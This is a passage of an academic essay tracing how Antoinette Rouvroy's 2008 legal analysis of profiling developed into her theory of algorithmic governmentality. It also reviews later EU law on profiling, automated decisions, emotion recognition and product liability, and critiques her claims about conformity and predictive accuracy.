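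Ambient law is more specific than Rouvroy's proposal about the protection people would receive, and it gives the legislature a clear role. Her proposal is more detailed about public involvement. The two could be combined, so that public deliberation determines the rules and engineers build them in. But the alcohol sensor is already a legal norm built into a machine, so ambient law could reproduce the problem it is supposed to solve. People need some way to contest built-in protections as well as built-in prohibitions.

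### Changes in the law since 2008

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives some help to the customer with the tagged watch. Its recitals mention "singling out" as a means of identifying someone, which suggests that a shop can identify her without knowing her name. In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for every organisation that holds them. An analytics company that cannot realistically identify the supermarket's customers may therefore fall outside the rules. The supermarket, which can identify them, must still tell them that it is passing on their data. Two months later, the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law.

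The Court has largely adopted the broad reading on inferred sensitive data. In C-184/20 (2022), a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, it held that publishing the name of someone's partner could count as processing sensitive data because it could indirectly reveal that person's sexual orientation. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even when the medicines did not require a prescription and might be for someone else. This is very close to Rouvroy's example of medicines in a supermarket. Neither judgment dealt with food, so it is less certain that data about the halal meat would count as sensitive.

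The GDPR also settles Rouvroy's question about implied consent, because consent now requires a statement or a clear affirmative action, and walking past a tag reader is neither. But the other legal grounds for processing data remain, and under the recitals direct marketing may be a legitimate interest. The customer can object to such marketing, though she again has to know about it and make the effort to object.

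Article 15 of the directive became Article 22 of the GDPR, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. It still covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If the shop relies on a contract or explicit consent, Article 22(3) entitles the customer to human intervention and a chance to contest the decision.

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice closed a gap that resembles Rouvroy's problem of distributed agency. A German credit agency calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans. The agency could say that it made no decision, and a bank could say that its decision was not fully automated. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it.

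The right to an explanation has become stronger. In C-203/22 (2025), a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. This makes profiles easier to challenge in court, as Rouvroy wanted, but only when they lead to a decision that Article 22 covers.

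Article 22 might apply to the car. Helbing argues in a practitioner's commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, that a simple if-then rule can make a "decision", and that measures with a purely factual outcome may count. But a right to human review is of little use to a driver who needs to leave immediately, and only an override in the car would help her.

The main change in liability law is a new product liability directive, adopted by the EU in 2024, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be sound. This addresses the Swiss warning about causes that nobody can isolate. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

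Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer could not use AI to detect frustration in employees' faces and rank their performance, as the system in Microsoft's patent application would have allowed. The ban does not cover shoppers, so a supermarket may still use a camera above the cereal shelf to read a customer's expression, subject to other rules.

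Article 25 of the GDPR comes closest to Rouvroy's and FIDIS's proposals on design. It requires data controllers to build data protection into their systems from the planning stage and, by default, to process only the data needed for each purpose. The supermarket could no longer defend recording everything by saying that the system came set up that way. But Rouvroy was mainly concerned with the accountability of the company that designed the system, and the duty falls instead on the shop that uses it. The GDPR also does little for public deliberation. When a controller has to assess the risks of a new system, Article 35 requires it to seek the views of the people affected, but only "where appropriate".

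## From the 2008 paper to the theory of algorithmic governmentality

Within five years of the 2008 article, Rouvroy had reversed several of its claims. She came to think that lawyers who treat profiling mainly as a breach of privacy or data protection miss most of what is new about it. Her view changed over four publications, though the first shows little sign of this.

### The census judgment

In *The Right to Informational Self-Determination and the Value of Self-Development* (2009), Rouvroy and Yves Poullet, a colleague at Namur, reused whole passages of the 2008 article, including its account of autonomy and its criticism of "reasonable expectations of privacy". Their main addition was a constitutional foundation, which they took from a German judgment about a census.

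In December 1983, the German Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of a census law that parliament had passed unanimously. The Court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's protection of human dignity and the free development of personality. Under this right, individuals decide in principle who may learn and use information about them.

The Court reasoned that people who do not know what others know about them cannot plan or decide freely. Someone who suspects that unusual behaviour will stay on record tries not to attract attention. If she expects officials to record her attendance at a meeting, she may stay away. The Court thought this harms the public as well as the individual, because a democracy depends on citizens who can act and cooperate.

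This is the same effect as anticipative conformity. The Court had no more measurements of it than Rouvroy did, but it considered the danger serious enough to justify a right.

Rouvroy and Poullet argued at length that "informational self-determination" does not mean owning one's data, though the phrase can suggest it. In their view, data about a person are not the building blocks of her self, and controlling them is a "necessary but insufficient" condition for living a self-determined life. Many facts also concern more than one party. In an example they borrowed from the privacy scholars Kang and Buchner, a customer buys a large amount of St John's wort, which raises the question of whether the customer or the shop owns the knowledge of the purchase.

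Their third argument was that if people could sell their data, many would do so for a small immediate reward, which would put those who refused at a disadvantage. Rouvroy and Poullet concluded that privacy is not something citizens are "entitled to barter", and that even a person's unambiguous consent does not make disproportionate processing lawful. The German Court had likewise denied that anyone has "absolute, unlimitable mastery" of their data. It allowed the state to interfere for a predominant public interest if no less intrusive means would suffice.

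The drawback is that somebody else then decides how much privacy a person must keep. A court or legislature may, for the sake of democracy, forbid a shopper to exchange her grocery record for a discount, even if she wants to. Rouvroy and Poullet accepted this because they thought privacy serves society as well as the person who holds the right.

### Algorithmic governmentality

A year later, Rouvroy changed her starting point. She and the philosopher Thomas Berns opened *Le nouveau pouvoir statistique* by claiming that mass recording, data mining and profiling are less a threat to individual rights than the instruments of a new way of governing (Rouvroy and Berns, 2010). They used "governing" in Foucault's broad sense of shaping what other people are able to do, which includes what shops and employers do as well as states.

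They argued that data protection law starts from an identified individual, whereas profiling works on fragments of many people's behaviour. Software combines the fragments into patterns and applies each pattern to anyone who fits it. A right to anonymity therefore only partly protects people from profiling.

Rouvroy and Berns gave the fullest definition of algorithmic governmentality in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (2013), published in the French journal *Réseaux*. They define it as a way of governing that relies on the automated collection, aggregation and analysis of masses of data to model, anticipate and influence possible behaviour in advance. They divide the process into three stages, which merge in practice.

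The first is collection, in which governments, companies and scientists store data by default, often before anyone knows what the data will be for. Individuals add more by posting about themselves, but most of these data are traces that people leave without deciding to share them. Because people don't feel that anything has been taken from them, they don't resist, and their consent means little. Some of the examples closely resemble MIAUCE's: software that analyses faces to measure a product's appeal, test the arrangement of goods on a shelf, or pick out a suspicious passenger.

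The second stage is data mining. Traditional statisticians tested a hypothesis, but data-mining software generates hypotheses from the data. The results look objective because nobody seems to have decided what to look for. In a 2014 talk in Paris, which opens Rouvroy and Stiegler (2016), *The Digital Regime of Truth*, Rouvroy stressed that this appearance is misleading, since even "raw" data take sophisticated work to produce, as data scientists clean them and strip away their context.

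Rouvroy and Berns did not object to correlations themselves, but they asked people to distinguish them from causes, to watch for self-fulfilling predictions, and to avoid basing important decisions on automated processing alone. Here they cited Article 15 of the 1995 directive, the rule on automated decisions that Rouvroy had left out in 2008. They thought it gave little protection against profiling, because the directive covered only personal data and profiling can work with anonymous data. Bygrave had been less pessimistic about Article 15.

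In the third stage, someone uses the profile to predict what an individual will do and acts on the prediction, for instance by setting an insurance premium, granting a loan or suggesting a purchase. Rouvroy and Berns expected such action to target people's surroundings more and more. Nobody has to forbid anything if the surroundings make disobedience unlikely. Whatever the person does next becomes new data, so even a failed prediction helps refine the model.

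Their main example is a plane ticket. A traveller looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa that leaves in three days and costs €180. She checks other sites, finds nothing cheaper, and returns half an hour later to a price of €230. On a different computer with a different internet address, the price is still €180. Rouvroy and Berns explain that the airline has classed her as a "captive traveller" and is counting on her to buy in alarm, before she has time to think.

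The figures are illustrative, and Rouvroy and Berns did not show that any airline had done this. The example also fits their theory less well than they believed. The traveller infers from the higher price that waiting will cost her more, so she is not simply reacting to a stimulus. The airline has used an old commercial trick to mislead her reasoning, but has not bypassed it.

In a footnote to another work from the same year, Rouvroy mentioned Farecast, a Microsoft service that used 225 billion flight and price records to predict fares and tell travellers when to buy. These predictions gave travellers information to consider when making their own decisions, so whether data mining bypasses people's judgment depends on what a company does with the results.

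In *The end(s) of critique*, a book chapter, Rouvroy (2013) called the kind of knowledge underlying algorithmic governmentality "data behaviourism". It predicts preferences and conduct "without considering the subject's psychological motivations, speeches or narratives". An airline making such predictions does not know whether a traveller is going to a funeral or a job interview, and it has no reason to ask. Rouvroy thought this was a serious loss because, following the philosopher Judith Butler, she held that people become subjects by giving an account of themselves, whether or not the account is true.

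### The viewer and the employee under the later theory

In 2008, Rouvroy feared that the new technologies would "interfere with the process through which individuals come to build their own personality". The television viewer might gradually become the person in her profile. By 2013, Rouvroy held that algorithmic governmentality "does not produce any kind of subject". On this view, the service works whether or not the viewer identifies with her profile or even knows about it. It matches fragments of her viewing with fragments of other people's, changes what it offers, and records the result. Rouvroy and Berns called the profile a "statistical double" with which people have no relationship.

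The theory of algorithmic governmentality fits a hidden recommender better than Hacking's looping effect does, and it also describes a different harm. Rouvroy and Berns argued that profiling makes the occasions for becoming a subject rarer, and rejected the idea that it dissolves the individual. For example, a viewer who asks a friend to suggest a film has to say what she likes, and in doing so may realise that she is tired of documentaries. If a recommender suggests the film instead, she doesn't have that conversation.

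Losing one conversation about films matters little, and Rouvroy and Berns granted that surroundings which spare people trivial choices might free their minds for better things. The argument is stronger when a bank refuses a loan without asking the applicant to explain her circumstances.

Rouvroy kept part of the older idea. In her 2014 talk, she worried that people who measure themselves by their popularity on social networks or by citations of their work come to see themselves as merely "hyperquantified". This is much closer to Hacking's view. The two accounts are compatible if one covers scores that people can see, which may change how they understand themselves, and the other covers hidden profiles, which change their surroundings.

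Rouvroy's clearest reversal concerns the monitored employee. In 2008, she wrote that observation and profiling create "very strong incentives for anticipative conformity". In 2013, she wrote that algorithmic governmentality "decreases the risks of anticipative conformity", and acknowledged that part of the surveillance studies community would disagree. She reasoned that visible surveillance produces norms people can broadly understand and adjust to, whereas a profile gives them no such norm.

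Rouvroy was right that people cannot imitate a norm they do not know. An employee can keep a calm face for a camera because she knows what calm looks like. If software predicts resignations from typing rhythm, lunch breaks and the order in which people open files, she cannot tell which behaviour would count in her favour.

But the employee will not necessarily relax. The German Court had argued that people hold back because they are unsure what others record and how they will use it, and Rouvroy had endorsed this reasoning in 2009. An employee who believes that anything she does might count has reason to be careful about all of it. The later claim is plausible only where people are unaware of profiling or indifferent to it, which is more likely while watching television than at work.

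Rouvroy's 2014 talk also contains a counterexample. She described software that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. The judge knows exactly what the system recommends and has a strong incentive to follow it, because a judge who releases someone against the recommendation takes personal responsibility for any later crime.

### Law, design and data protection

Rouvroy's concern about the car that will not start changed little in her later work. In 2010, Rouvroy and Berns proposed three "metarights", or capacities that law presupposes without stating them: to forget and be forgotten, to disobey, and to account for one's actions. The driver with the sick child needs the last two. Rouvroy and Berns added that disobedience can improve the law, because a judge who finds a rule unjust can say so publicly and press the legislature to change it.

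In *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy generalized this into a contrast between law, which threatens people with punishment but leaves them able to disobey, and algorithmic government, which takes that ability away. She also defended the slowness of courts because delay gives people time to contest a norm.

The contrast is overstated, because states also use locks and prison walls, and many profiles lead to a human procedure. Rouvroy and Berns mentioned that tax authorities keep profiles of typical fraudsters. If such a profile leads to an audit, the taxpayer has to produce her records and explain them, so profiling gives her an occasion to account for herself. The driver has no such occasion because the car acts directly on the prediction.

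Rouvroy's view of design changed less than it first appears. In 2008 she wanted democracy-sensitive design, and in 2010 she and Berns still wanted political scrutiny to begin when officials and companies plan research projects. But they were wary of consortia like MIAUCE, in which social scientists worked alongside engineers. Industrial companies led these consortia, and Rouvroy and Berns doubted that critics inside them would question the way of governing that the technology served.

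In a 2013 chapter, Rouvroy dismissed privacy-enhancing and transparency-enhancing technologies as "disabled" because they operate within the system they are supposed to challenge. She thought people would have no time or place to contest a profile even if everything became transparent. Although she had lost faith in tools that give individuals information, she still had faith in design. The chapter ends by proposing that people redesign technologies where necessary and protect that goal by law.

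Rouvroy's objection to these tools is only partly right. An employee gains very little from seeing her profile if she has nobody to appeal to. But if she can appeal, she needs to know what the profile contains in order to contest it, so the courts that Rouvroy valued depend on the kind of disclosure she dismissed.

Rouvroy was least fair to data protection law. In 2008 she had called privacy and data protection the closest legal proxies for autonomy. In a 2009 chapter, she and Poullet blamed "possessive individualism" for encouraging people to misread data protection as a property right. By 2013 she was writing of "the possessive individualism of data protection regimes", attributing the misreading to the law itself. She gave no argument for this change, and the 2009 chapter contains two good arguments against it: the German Constitutional Court denied that individuals have absolute mastery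 over their data, and consent cannot justify disproportionate processing.

She also called the autonomous legal subject a "functional fiction", but one that the law has to presuppose. This is a smaller break with the 2008 paper, because she had already treated autonomy there as a matter of degree that no law could guarantee. In 2008, however, she saw the law as protecting some of the conditions in which people learn to choose, whereas in 2013 she saw it mainly as providing a setting in which they have to speak for themselves.

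The 2008 article therefore only partly foreshadowed the later theory. It already contained the ideas that profiles help to produce what they describe, that power can work by adapting people's surroundings, and that people cannot contest a rule they are unable to break. But the later claims about conformity and data protection contradict the article.

Rouvroy's citations also suggest that she regarded the 2008 article as a legal study and not as the first version of her theory. Neither of the 2013 works lists it among its references. Both cite the 2010 article, which cites the 2008 article only for its assessment of European data protection law.

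### Does it matter whether the predictions work?

In *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy called the question of whether algorithms make valid predictions "not really crucial" to her inquiry. She wanted to know what people lose when they stop interpreting and judging for themselves, which they may lose even if the predictions are good. By 2014 she was arguing that such systems produce hypotheses that are useful without being verified. She had also stopped calling data behaviourism a new "truth regime" and spoke instead of a "crisis of regimes of truth".

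One of her examples from 2014 supports her. In it, life insurers search online forums for victims of domestic violence and charge them more because they are more likely to die early. More accurate predictions would make this worse, since the insurers would find more of the victims. The objection that society ought to share the risk does not depend on any error. Rouvroy had made a similar point about insurers in her 2008 reply to Posner.

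In other cases accuracy matters a great deal. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, 50 of whom will resign within a year. Its software correctly flags 40 of the 50 who will leave (80%) and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 who will stay (10%). Of the 135 people flagged, 95, or 70%, would have stayed. If the firm stops training the people flagged, most of those harmed will have been flagged by mistake, and a more accurate system would spare many of them.

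Some of the 95 may then resign because the firm has stopped training them, and the firm will record these resignations as correct predictions. Rouvroy called this kind of effect "backward performativity". But nobody can identify it without asking whether the original predictions were right, the question she set aside.

She also claimed that when a system is meant to prevent what it predicts, the proportion of false alarms is "impossible to assess". The firm could assess it by choosing some flagged employees at random, treating them normally and counting how many resigned. An airport could hardly do the same with suspected terrorists, so her claim is much stronger for security than for employment or marketing.

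Accuracy matters most for the legal side of Rouvroy's earlier work, because Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights includes a necessity test. If a camera system cannot detect dangerous crowding on an escalator, it does not serve the aim meant to justify it, and a court can reject it without any theory of the subject. Rouvroy gave up one of the simplest objections to the systems she had studied in 2008 by treating accuracy as a side issue.
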